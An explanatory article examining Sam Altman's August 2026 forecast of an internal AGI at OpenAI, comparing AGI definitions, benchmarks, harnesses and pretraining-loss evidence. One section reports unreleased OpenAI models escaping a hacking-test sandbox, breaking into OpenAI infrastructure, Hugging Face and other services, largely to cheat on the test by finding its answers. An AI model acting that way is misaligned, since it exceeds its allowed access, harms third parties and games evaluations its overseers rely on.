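# Sam Altman's August 2026 statement that OpenAI will have an internal AGI by the end of the year

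## What Altman, Chen and Brockman told TIME

On 26 August 2026, TIME magazine published a long article about OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that by the end of the year the company would have an internal system that he would call AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said OpenAI was about 80% of the way there. Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, said that in two years people may look back on the present as the time when AGI arrived.

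OpenAI's founders set the company up to build AGI, so it matters when its chief executive gives a date for it. But the date is harder to interpret than it seems, mostly because there is no agreed test for AGI.

### AGI, models and agents

The "general" in AGI means that one system could do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract or tracking down a software fault, about as well as the people who do them for a living. A chess program that can beat every living player doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. There is no settled standard for how many kinds of work an AGI has to cover, or how well. OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Much of the alarm about the field concerns a stage beyond AGI called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans.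 In a 2015 essay, which TIME recalled in an earlier explainer, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity."

The AI in question runs on models. A model is a very large collection of numbers, together with a program that uses them to turn an input (a question, an image, a page of code) into an output. A computer sets these numbers through training. It runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Companies like OpenAI train models in stages. In the first, called pretraining, the model is trained to predict the next piece of text in a vast store of writing and code. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever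 behaviour scored well.

An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a terminal, whereas a plain chatbot answers and then waits. An agent needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies memory, tools and supervision.

### A company trying to catch up

The technology journalist Alex Heath wrote the TIME article, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). He spent two weeks at the company, interviewed more than 20 people and had over two hours with Altman. TIME ran the piece in its business section, with a subtitle about the leaders' vision for the company's future. Altman's forecast was therefore a remark in a company profile, not a research result or a statement to regulators or investors. Heath also released a podcast interview with Altman for paying subscribers of his own publication, Sources. Its description in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's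 next model and the AI backlash* lists reaching AGI among the topics. One sentence of Altman's about safety appears word for word in both the podcast's description and coverage of the TIME article, so the podcast and the article probably draw on the same conversations.

The "reboot" of the title was a response to a bad year. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers, had pulled ahead, largely through its coding agent, Claude Code. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), which summarises Heath's reporting, Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to twelve months) had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI. Anthropic also had the higher private valuation, according to iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox*. "We clearly had some missteps as a company," Altman told Heath, and he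 said OpenAI had fallen behind in product direction and pretraining. OpenAI began winding down its Sora video app, its Atlas browser and a partnership with Disney, and moved resources to its own coding agent, Codex. In July, its revenue from businesses passed its revenue from consumers for the first time.

OpenAI had also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run after unreleased models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In 2026, 14 executives left, according to a Business Insider count cited by eWeek. The company was also preparing for a possible stock listing by 2027 while reportedly planning to spend around $750 billion on computing through 2030.

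A company in that position gains when investors believe AGI is close, which is a reason to discount what its executives say about AGI, though how much is less clear. In the same interviews, Altman conceded a failure in core research and defended a delay to the company's biggest training run, neither of which is an obvious thing to tell potential investors. A cynic could reply that candour about safety is also good publicity. The incentive alone doesn't show whether Altman believed his forecast.

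### The three statements

Most English-language readers saw Altman's forecast in paraphrase. eWeek paraphrased him as saying that by the end of the year OpenAI will have an internal system that "the company would call AGI".

He also said he expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". OpenAI was then showing Astra to selected customers, and launched it a week later, on 3 September, as GPT-6 Astra. eWeek presents the remark as something Altman told TIME, while Axios (2026) places it at a preview of Astra for VIP customers, which Heath attended. Both can be true, but the setting matters a little, because people tend to be less guarded when showing a new product to their best customers.

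Altman called Astra AGI-like but kept the word AGI itself for something he expected by December, so he presumably had a later or more complete system in mind. (On 2 September he told Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon".) The remark also hints that he looks for invention before he uses the word. The charter's wording instead emphasizes paid work in general, most of which involves very little invention. An AI system might find new theorems and still be unable to run a payroll department for a month without somebody stepping in.

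Chen estimated that OpenAI is "80% of the way" to AGI. iPhone in Canada then defines AGI as software that outmatches humans at most economically valuable tasks, which is a light rewording of the charter's definition. That definition is the outlet's wording and not part of the quotation. Chen may well have had it in mind, but the quotation doesn't show that he did, or what scale the 80% is based on.

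Less has to happen for Brockman's remark to come true than for Altman's or Chen's. He described how people might look back on the present in two years, which doesn't depend on any event happening by a particular date. He could be right even if nobody in 2026 can say which week AGI arrived.

The statements do not quite agree on where OpenAI stood in August. Altman described the system as still to come, Chen put OpenAI four-fifths of the way there, and Brockman allowed that AGI might already be arriving. The most natural way to reconcile them seems to be that AGI comes gradually, with no sharp line to cross. All three could then be describing the same state of affairs and differ only in when they would start using the word. But without a sharp line, a deadline for reaching AGI loses much of its meaning.

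### Altman's sentence, part by part

Only Altman gave a date, and his sentence has four parts that each do some work.

The end of the year, 31 December 2026, was 127 days after publication. Altman was stating an expectation, not a commitment. The date is surprising given the paused training run. According to iPhone in Canada, that run's model was meant to be OpenAI's biggest leap in performance so far. A week after the TIME article, Altman told Axios that from now on OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", alignment being the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. So either his forecast did not depend on the paused run, or he assumed that it would restart and finish in time. His published remarks don't make clear which. The first seems more likely because he already had unreleased models to look at, but this is a guess.

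An internal system is one that OpenAI has built but not released to customers. Limiting the forecast to such a system makes it much easier to fulfil, because the system doesn't have to be cheap enough to sell, reliable enough that customers keep paying, or safe enough to release to the public. Even a system that needed a large part of a data center to do one researcher's job would fulfil the forecast. Outsiders also couldn't check the claim in the usual way, by trying the system themselves.

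A system is broader than a model, and can be a model with its harness or a group of agents working on one problem. eWeek relates that Heath saw 16 agents work together on a research-level mathematics problem at a customer demonstration. The newsletter issue that carried Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) also noted that what a model can do depends more and more on its harness. OpenAI could therefore reach Altman's mark by putting better software around a model it already has, without training a new one. The word "system" also makes the comparison with people less clear, because "outperform" could be true of hundreds of agents against one accountant but false of a single agent against one accountant.

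Altman said that OpenAI would have a system he would call AGI, not simply that it would have AGI. That is a prediction about his own use of the word as much as about the system. The "would" in "would call" is also loose, because he was saying how he would describe the system without promising to describe it to anybody.

This part of the statement changed most as others repeated it. Altman gave his own judgement, but eWeek's paraphrase made it the company's. Latent Space turned it into a public declaration, writing that Altman "estimates they'll declare AGI achieved internally by December 2026". Neither change looks like bad faith, since people often treat a company and its chief executive as the same, but the three versions would come true under different conditions.

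### Three readings of the forecast

It helps to give the versions names and keep them apart.

- The opinion reading: by 31 December 2026 OpenAI has an internal system to which Altman would apply the word AGI.
- The Charter reading: by that date OpenAI has an internal system that meets the definition in its 2018 charter.
- The declaration reading: by that date OpenAI, as a company or through its board, formally declares that it has built AGI.

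Altman's words commit him only to the opinion reading. The best evidence for it would be his own testimony, but he would be judging a claim in which he has a stake. The claim still has some content, because if OpenAI's internal systems disappointed him, he would have to say so, keep quiet, or stretch the meaning of "AGI", and stretching it would probably be noticeable. His opinion is also some evidence about the systems, since he has seen them at work and almost nobody outside the company has. But learning that Altman would call a system AGI mainly tells outsiders that it impressed him, and they need to know his standard before concluding much else.

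The Charter reading is about what the system can do. It is the most informative of these claims and the hardest to check, since someone would have to compare the system with people across most of the paid work in an economy. It can also differ from the opinion reading. If Altman cares most about invention, he could apply the word to a system that does brilliant research but cannot do most jobs, or withhold it from an unoriginal system that can. Press accounts make the two readings easy to confuse. eWeek, for example, gives the charter's definition in one sentence and Altman's forecast in the next, so a reader naturally assumes the forecast uses that definition. Altman may have meant it that way, but the paraphrase of his remarks doesn't include him saying so.

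Checking the declaration reading takes no technical knowledge, only a look at what OpenAI has published. Because the check covers only OpenAI's statements, it is a poor guide to the system itself. With the same system, a company can declare early because the announcement is worth money, or hold back because it would bring trouble.

Brockman soon used the term AGI in a way that fell well short of a formal declaration. At a press briefing for the launch of Astra, he spoke warmly of AGI, and someone asked whether OpenAI was now formally declaring that it had achieved it. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report by the journalist Frederic Lardinois quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

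## What OpenAI means by AGI

OpenAI's one official definition of AGI, from its charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though people at the company have since used several others. The charter doesn't include a test, a threshold, or a description of which people to compare the systems with. These omissions hardly mattered in 2018, when no system came close to meeting the definition, but they matter a lot for a forecast about December 2026 because the same system can meet the definition on a loose reading and fail it on a strict one.

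### The charter's wording, clause by clause

"Highly autonomous" excludes a system that works well only while a person steers it, but autonomy is a matter of degree. Most people would call an agent highly autonomous if it kept a company's books for a month and an accountant then looked over the result in ten minutes, but not if the accountant had to check every entry. It is also unclear whether the system must work alone or only be capable of it. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, avoids the problem by leaving autonomy out of its definition of AGI. It grades autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, and points out that a company could build an AGI and choose not to let it act alone.

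"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans. A system could draft contracts better than a random adult and still be worse than every working lawyer. The sensible comparison is with people who do the job for a living, which is how Aguilera Briones (2026) reads the charter in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. Aguilera Briones notes that even then, OpenAI has not said which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision is allowed, what it may cost or how long it may take.

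Suppose a system writes slightly better contracts than a lawyer but uses $5,000 of computing on each, while the lawyer charges $1,000. The system outperforms the lawyer on quality, but no client would switch to it. Or suppose 99 out of 100 of its contracts are better than the lawyer's, but the other contains a blunder that ruins the client. Reliability seems to be part of the ordinary meaning of "outperform", so that system probably shouldn't count as outperforming the lawyer. It is less clear whether a system should also be ruled out for costing too much.

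It is also unclear how far ahead of humans the system has to be. Morris and colleagues match the charter's threshold with a level at which AI does as well as the top 1% of skilled adults. They say so in half a sentence, and the match isn't obvious, because a system slightly better than the median lawyer already outperforms most lawyers.

"Most" presumably means more than half, but it is unclear whether that is measured in tasks, jobs, hours or wages. The choice between tasks and jobs may matter more than any other. If every job consisted of ten tasks, and AI were better than people at six of them but couldn't do the other four, it would outperform people at most tasks in the economy without being able to do any job from start to finish.

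The remaining phrase, "economically valuable work", literally includes bricklaying, nursing and cooking. Morris and colleagues doubt that the charter therefore requires robots, because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, since OpenAI wrote the charter three years earlier, when it still had a robotics team. Morris and colleagues also object that some signs of intelligence, such as emotional insight, may have no clear market value, though they concede that emotional insight might have indirect value, for example by helping a chief executive succeed.

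Morris and colleagues also object that a definition based on economic value seems to require deployment, since a system earns nothing until somebody uses it. Legal or ethical obstacles can keep a capable system out of use, so they would count what a system could do. If Altman's forecast uses the Charter's definition, it also has to be judged by what the system could do, because an internal system isn't yet doing most of the work outside OpenAI.

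### A small economy with invented numbers

The effect of these choices is easiest to see in a made-up economy that pays $100 million a year in wages.

| Kind of work | Yearly wages | Does the AI outperform people? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and data analysis | $18 million | Yes |
| Bookkeeping, billing and correspondence | $18 million | Yes |
| Management, sales and legal work | $24 million | No |
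| Nursing and childcare | $20 million | No |
| Building, driving and repairs | $20 million | No |

The first three rows cover work done at a computer, for which people are paid a total of $60 million. The AI outperforms people on $36 million of that work. It is therefore an AGI if only computer work counts, since that is 60% of the total, but not if all work counts, since the share is then 36%.

More generally, let *c* be the share of all wages that goes to computer work, and *p* the share of computer work on which the AI leads. If the AI can do no physical work, it leads on *c* × *p* of the economy, which is more than half only if *p* is greater than 1/(2*c*). Here *c* is 0.6, so the AI would have to lead on more than 83% of computer work. If computer work earned less than half of all wages, even an AI that was better than everyone at all of it would lead on less than half of the economy.

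Requiring autonomy can also reverse the result. If the AI's bookkeeping is only good when a person checks each entry, a strict reader would not count the second row in the AI's favor. The AI would then lead on $18 million of the $60 million in computer work, or 30%.

Wages also shift once the AI goes on sale. Suppose it is so cheap that pay for the work in the first two rows halves, from $36 million to $18 million. All computer work is now worth $42 million, and the AI leads on 43% of it. The AI is as good as before, but it no longer counts as an AGI because it made the work it does less valuable. Fixing the list of jobs and their weights at some date would solve this. Aguilera Briones mentions a threshold from forecasting work that does so, which AI would meet if it could automate more than 90% of the economic roles that existed in 2025. OpenAI has not set such a date.

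Altman's forecast is much easier to believe if only computer work counts. Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that physical abilities seemed to lag behind the rest, and the writer Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, still listed making a sandwich among the things AI could not do. This gives us a reason to think Altman meant only computer work, if he had the charter in mind at all, but not a reason to read the charter itself that way.

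### The five levels and other yardsticks

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a scale for tracking progress towards AGI. Bloomberg obtained the details, and Metz and Ghaffary (2024) reported that executives had drawn up the levels and considered them a work in progress. There are five:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
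3. Agents, which can spend several days taking actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which can come up with new inventions.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an entire organization.

At the time, OpenAI placed itself at level 1, close to level 2. It didn't label any level as AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, wondered whether AGI was level 4, level 5 or a future level 6. The Decoder, a German technology site, equated the charter definition of AGI with level 5.

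That is a reasonable guess, though level 5 and the charter's definition don't quite match. Running an organization requires a system to coordinate many kinds of work, which isn't part of the charter's definition. On the other hand, an AI that could run a ten-person software firm would reach level 5 on a generous reading without being able to do most of the work in an economy. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that OpenAI's upper levels already meet the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general domains. If so, AGI should come somewhere below level 5.

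AI may also not reach the levels in the order they are numbered. A system could make discoveries (level 4) while still losing track of a three-day office task (level 3). Wired reported in 2025 that OpenAI also had an unpublished paper on levels of AI capability. Outsiders can't hold the company to a scale it hasn't published, so that paper doesn't do much to explain what Altman meant.

OpenAI has defined AGI even more loosely elsewhere. In early 2024, OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* described it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy. A system that answered every question better than an expert but acted only when asked could well qualify. In dealings with Microsoft, OpenAI at one point tied AGI to roughly $100 billion in profits, as the software developer Simon Willison has noted. In April 2026, four months before the TIME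 article, Altman (2026) restated the company's mission in *Our principles*, keeping the word AGI but leaving out the definition. He also wrote of putting "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible, without explaining what makes an AI truly general.

Altman also linked AGI to invention, in the remark about Astra that eWeek quoted. Invention is level 4 on the 2024 scale, one below the top. It is an odd test of AGI, because most people never invent anything that matters and so would fail it, and because a machine can pass without being general. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and Morris and colleagues judge that it does this better than the world's top scientists. Its predictions were new and they mattered, so it passes on a generous reading of "invents", even though it can't write a letter.

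The opposite case is a system that handles insurance claims, customer complaints, routine programming and tax returns without help, always a little better than the typical employee, but never has an original idea. If jobs like these make up most paid computer work, the system is an AGI under the narrower version of the charter definition. It fails the invention test, and it is unclear whether it is "generally smarter than humans". Altman did say "AGI-like", and he may think of invention as the last ability missing from a system that can already do the rest. In that case, the other abilities also need a standard, which he didn't give.

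### DeepMind's levels

Researchers outside OpenAI have tried to be more exact. Morris and colleagues compared nine existing definitions and then proposed their own scheme, which grades a system by how well it performs and over how wide a range of tasks. They distinguish five levels of performance:

- Emerging: as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
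- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Exceptional: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

"Skilled" adults here are those who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, which have to include learning new skills. Physical tasks aren't required. In September 2023 the group judged ChatGPT competent at short essays and simple programming but only emerging at most other tasks, which made it an Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI came closest to what most people had meant by "AGI", and that no public system had reached it.

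Competent AGI is a higher standard than it sounds because the comparison group changes with the task. The system has to match typical translators at translation, typical statisticians at statistics, and so on across most skills, which no single person can do.

The scheme still lacks a test that anyone could run. Morris and colleagues did not choose the tasks for one, and they declined to say what share a system must pass, though they guessed it would be very high but below 100%. They also sort systems into just two kinds, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five grades of generality instead. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), the follow-up to DeepMind's levels, lists the human mental abilities that an AGI should match. It also acknowledges that existing tests miss parts of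 human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Morris told Scientific American that people like the levels because they are "a very practical, empirical definition". They are more practical than the charter, but nobody could yet use them to determine whether a system is AGI.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does set a numerical threshold. Its 33 authors include critics of the AI industry as well as people who build AI. The paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and it measures this with ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists derived this classification of human mental abilities from over a century of intelligence tests, by looking at which tests the same people tend to do well on. Each ability is worth ten points,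 divided among narrower skills, and an AI that scores all 100 points counts as AGI.

They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
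| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

A third of the improvement came from vision and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked. Neither model got any points for storing long-term memories. A typical task is to recall a grocery list that somebody mentioned the day before. Both got four of the ten points for retrieval because they came up with ideas quickly but often stated falsehoods as fact.

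Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the totals depend heavily on weighting the ten abilities equally. GPT-5 got 36 points out of 40, or 90%, on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning, which cover much of what an office worker does with text. But the group also compares a mind to an engine held back by its worst parts, and GPT-5 would get zero if it were scored by its weakest ability. They warn that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

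Engineers can supply some memory from outside a model by feeding it a very long text on each occasion or letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues regard these as workarounds that hide a weakness. Under the charter definition, it shouldn't matter where the memory is as long as the work gets done. A model in a good harness could therefore be much closer to AGI by OpenAI's definition than by the Hendrycks definition.

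In other respects their definition is easier to meet. It requires only what well-educated people commonly know and can do, not professional know-how. An AI with 100 points would resemble a bright graduate on the first day of a job, but without physical skills. It would not necessarily outperform experienced lawyers or accountants, let alone nurses, whose work is partly physical.

As of August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so no model from that year, including Astra, had an official score. In October 2025, the group thought a score of 100 was unlikely within the next year. In a companion essay, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), group member Adam Khoja and the journalist Hiscott gave a 50% chance of a score of 95 or more by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Khoja later said that newer models had made him more confident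 in those figures. He and Altman could both be right, because Khoja is predicting a score and Altman is predicting what he himself will call AGI.

### Whether the word is too vague to use

Some researchers therefore conclude that people should stop relying on the word. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects definitions that have little in common. One requires flexibility and reliability comparable to a human's, while another requires an AI that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. The two could be a few years or decades of progress apart, and a company that promises "AGI" without further detail could mean either.

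Aguilera Briones goes further and argues that the definitions measure different things, so better evidence about the systems won't settle the dispute. Aguilera Briones took the claim that existing AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks, and tested it against the main families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under definitions for which performance on a chosen set of tasks was enough. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the ten-ability score, and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It couldn't be settled under definitions like OpenAI's, because there was too little evidence on whether AI could replace workers. A single author chose and scored the definitions, so another scorer might get somewhat different results, but it is hard to dispute that the definitions disagree.

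The disagreement matters in practice because anyone can pick the definition that suits them. After Astra's release, the consultancy Forrester published *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. By Forrester's own scoring, Astra had only just passed two of the three criteria.

The usual reply is that vague words can still be useful. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't. Similarly, a pocket calculator isn't an AGI under any definition here, while a system that could do every job, alone, better and more cheaply than the best people, and that also made important discoveries, would be one under all of them. This also answers part of Aguilera Briones's argument, because a capable enough system would meet every definition even if they measure different things, and that would settle whether it was AGI.

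But clear cases help only with systems that are far from the border, and a wide range of systems are close to it. Morris and colleagues cite Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year were already AGI. Yet GPT-4 got only 27 points out of 100 on the ten-ability score. If people can disagree this much about what counts as AGI, the term is good enough for saying that AGI was nowhere near in 1990, but poor for saying whether it will arrive by the end of a particular year.

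Ruling out AGI is still easier than confirming it. Morris and colleagues note that a tester can show a system falls short of a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A few persistent failures at ordinary office work would be strong evidence against a claim of AGI, whichever definition Altman prefers.

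## What an internal system is and what outsiders can know of it

Outsiders can't test an internal system themselves, so they have to judge Altman's forecast from indirect evidence.

### From training run to product

Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a piece of text but makes a poor assistant. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that pretraining gives a model knowledge, further training (including reinforcement learning) lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply it. The company then tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards, lowers the running cost to what customers will pay, and finds enough computers to serve them. It often lets a few customers try the model before the full release.

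The company's own staff can use the model long before all this is done. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company found on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Astra launched almost four weeks later, so OpenAI had a working version internally for at least that long before the launch.

Some models are never released. A laboratory may train one only to test a method, or hold back a finished one because it is dangerous or because competitors would learn from it. It can also use a large, expensive model to write training examples for a cheaper one, and sell only the cheaper one. A laboratory will therefore often have a better model than any it sells, and the size of the difference matters most.

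In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI wasn't hiding models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. He said it was testing prototypes and components but had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than its public ones. This doesn't rule out a prototype that was brilliant at mathematics but useless at everything else, because that wouldn't have counted as a complete system.

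He could hardly say the same in late 2026. OpenAI has since published a measurement of an internal model that is ahead of GPT-6.2, its newest release, and its unreleased models have produced important results in mathematics and cryptography. The gap seems to have opened after he spoke in 2025, so these results don't show that he was wrong then.

### The Hugging Face breach and the paused run

Of OpenAI's internal models, outsiders know most about one that the company never intended to release. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Some of them got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were largely trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two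 weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity in the incident to an internal-only research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had begun training models of this kind in May and June. It disclosed its role in the incident on 21 July, and Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reported the disclosure the next day. The public might never have heard of the model if it had stayed inside its test environment.

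The breach is good evidence that the model could hack, but weak evidence that it was close to AGI, because hacking is only one kind of work. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed for *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, pointed out that the models were still working on a task people had given them, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. He was arguing about the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes humanity. His points are a weaker reason to doubt that the model was close to AGI, since the charter doesn't require a system to choose its own goals.

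eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* notes that OpenAI's response was narrower than the word "pause" suggests. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Separately, it put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to check how the models behaved. OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 26 August, the day TIME published Altman's forecast, OpenAI confirmed that the largest run was still on hold.

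On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models, now without internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This probably includes the largest planned run, but OpenAI could have resumed training these models and still postponed that run.

Even if the run started that day, only 69 days were left in the year. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), mentions in *gw's Shortform* outside estimates of three to four months for the biggest training runs. At that pace, the run would finish between late January and late February 2027. The comparison is loose because gw was discussing pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. Engineers also save copies of the model during a reinforcement-learning run, so they can test and use it before the run finishes. The pause therefore made a December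 date harder to meet but didn't rule it out, and Altman may have had a different model in mind.

KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the restart also covered internal use of the most advanced models. After the breach, OpenAI had locked away the weights (the numbers set in training) of the model mainly responsible. A company can therefore have a system that its own staff are not allowed to run, and Altman's statement would cover such a system.

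### Where the model ends and the system begins

Altman forecast a system, and the same model can be part of a weak system or a strong one. In August 2026, for example, the chip company Nvidia announced a result on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small video games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Nvidia's harness, the software around the model, reportedly raised the score of Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, from about 30% to 100% without changing the model's weights.

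François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, objected that Nvidia had used the public demonstration set. Developers can study public games before they write the harness, and some of what they learn can end up in it, for example as advice about what to try first. Running the same harness on games its developers have never seen would test for this. If the score fell back to about 30%, most of the improvement would have come from the people who wrote the harness, whereas a score near 100% would show that the model and harness together can work out unfamiliar games.

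A harness should count as part of the system, but only if its developers wrote it without knowing the tasks and it works for many kinds of task. If engineers had to write a separate harness for bookkeeping, for contracts and for each of a thousand other jobs, much of the generality would come from them rather than from the model. That would not be the case if the model could write its own harness for a new job.

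A harness also affects how a model behaves. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran in ChatGPT's normal harness with its standing instructions. A report on an internal model is therefore hard to interpret unless it describes the harness.

A team of agents should count too, as long as no person has to manage it. The charter refers to "systems" in the plural, and people usually accept that a law firm can handle a lawsuit even if no single lawyer there could do it alone. A team can also be much more likely to succeed than one agent. If one agent has a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 16 agents working independently solves it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. But that only helps if somebody can tell which answer is right. A computer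 can often check a mathematical proof, whereas a client may not find out for years whether legal advice was right. A team's success at mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how it would do at most office work.

If an internal system impresses Altman, outsiders would also need to know how much computing it used before they could tell what had impressed him. The same model might pass a test with a week of computing and fail it with an hour's worth. In October 2025, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it would be acceptable to let a model use a whole data center to think about a truly significant scientific problem, according to *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*. The charter sets no limit on running cost, so such a system could qualify as AGI, but OpenAI could run only a few at once.

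### The pretraining-loss record

OpenAI published its most direct evidence about an unreleased model on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To compute the loss, take the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average over the whole text:

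loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), where *N* is the number of tokens.

If a model assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to the right tokens in a three-token text, its loss would be about 0.77, where lower is better.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. OpenAI's post gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct token was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for the 0.76 model. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but he didn't identify any loss value as AGI.

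METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, then calculated how fast the loss was falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times. At the faster rate, it would take five to six months to get from 0.76 to Pachocki's next window.

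Faster progress also makes internal models matter more, because the same release delay leaves the public further behind. If OpenAI always released a model three months after measuring it, the internal model would have been ahead of the public one by less than 0.01 at the old rate of progress, but by about 0.04 at the new rate.

The "seven times" figure doesn't describe the internal model, because Cotra and colleagues plotted that model but left it out of the fit. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. So outsiders know that OpenAI has a model that predicts the company's code better than the one it sells, which is useful but far from knowing that it has an AGI.

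It is also unclear what the acceleration means. gw argues that it may mostly be OpenAI catching up. In gw's view, the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research to its next few models. That fits Altman's admission to TIME that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining. Anthropic's figures also give the argument some support. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling earlier while OpenAI's was fairly flat. If gw is right, the steep part of the curve may not last. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, though he doubts it himself.

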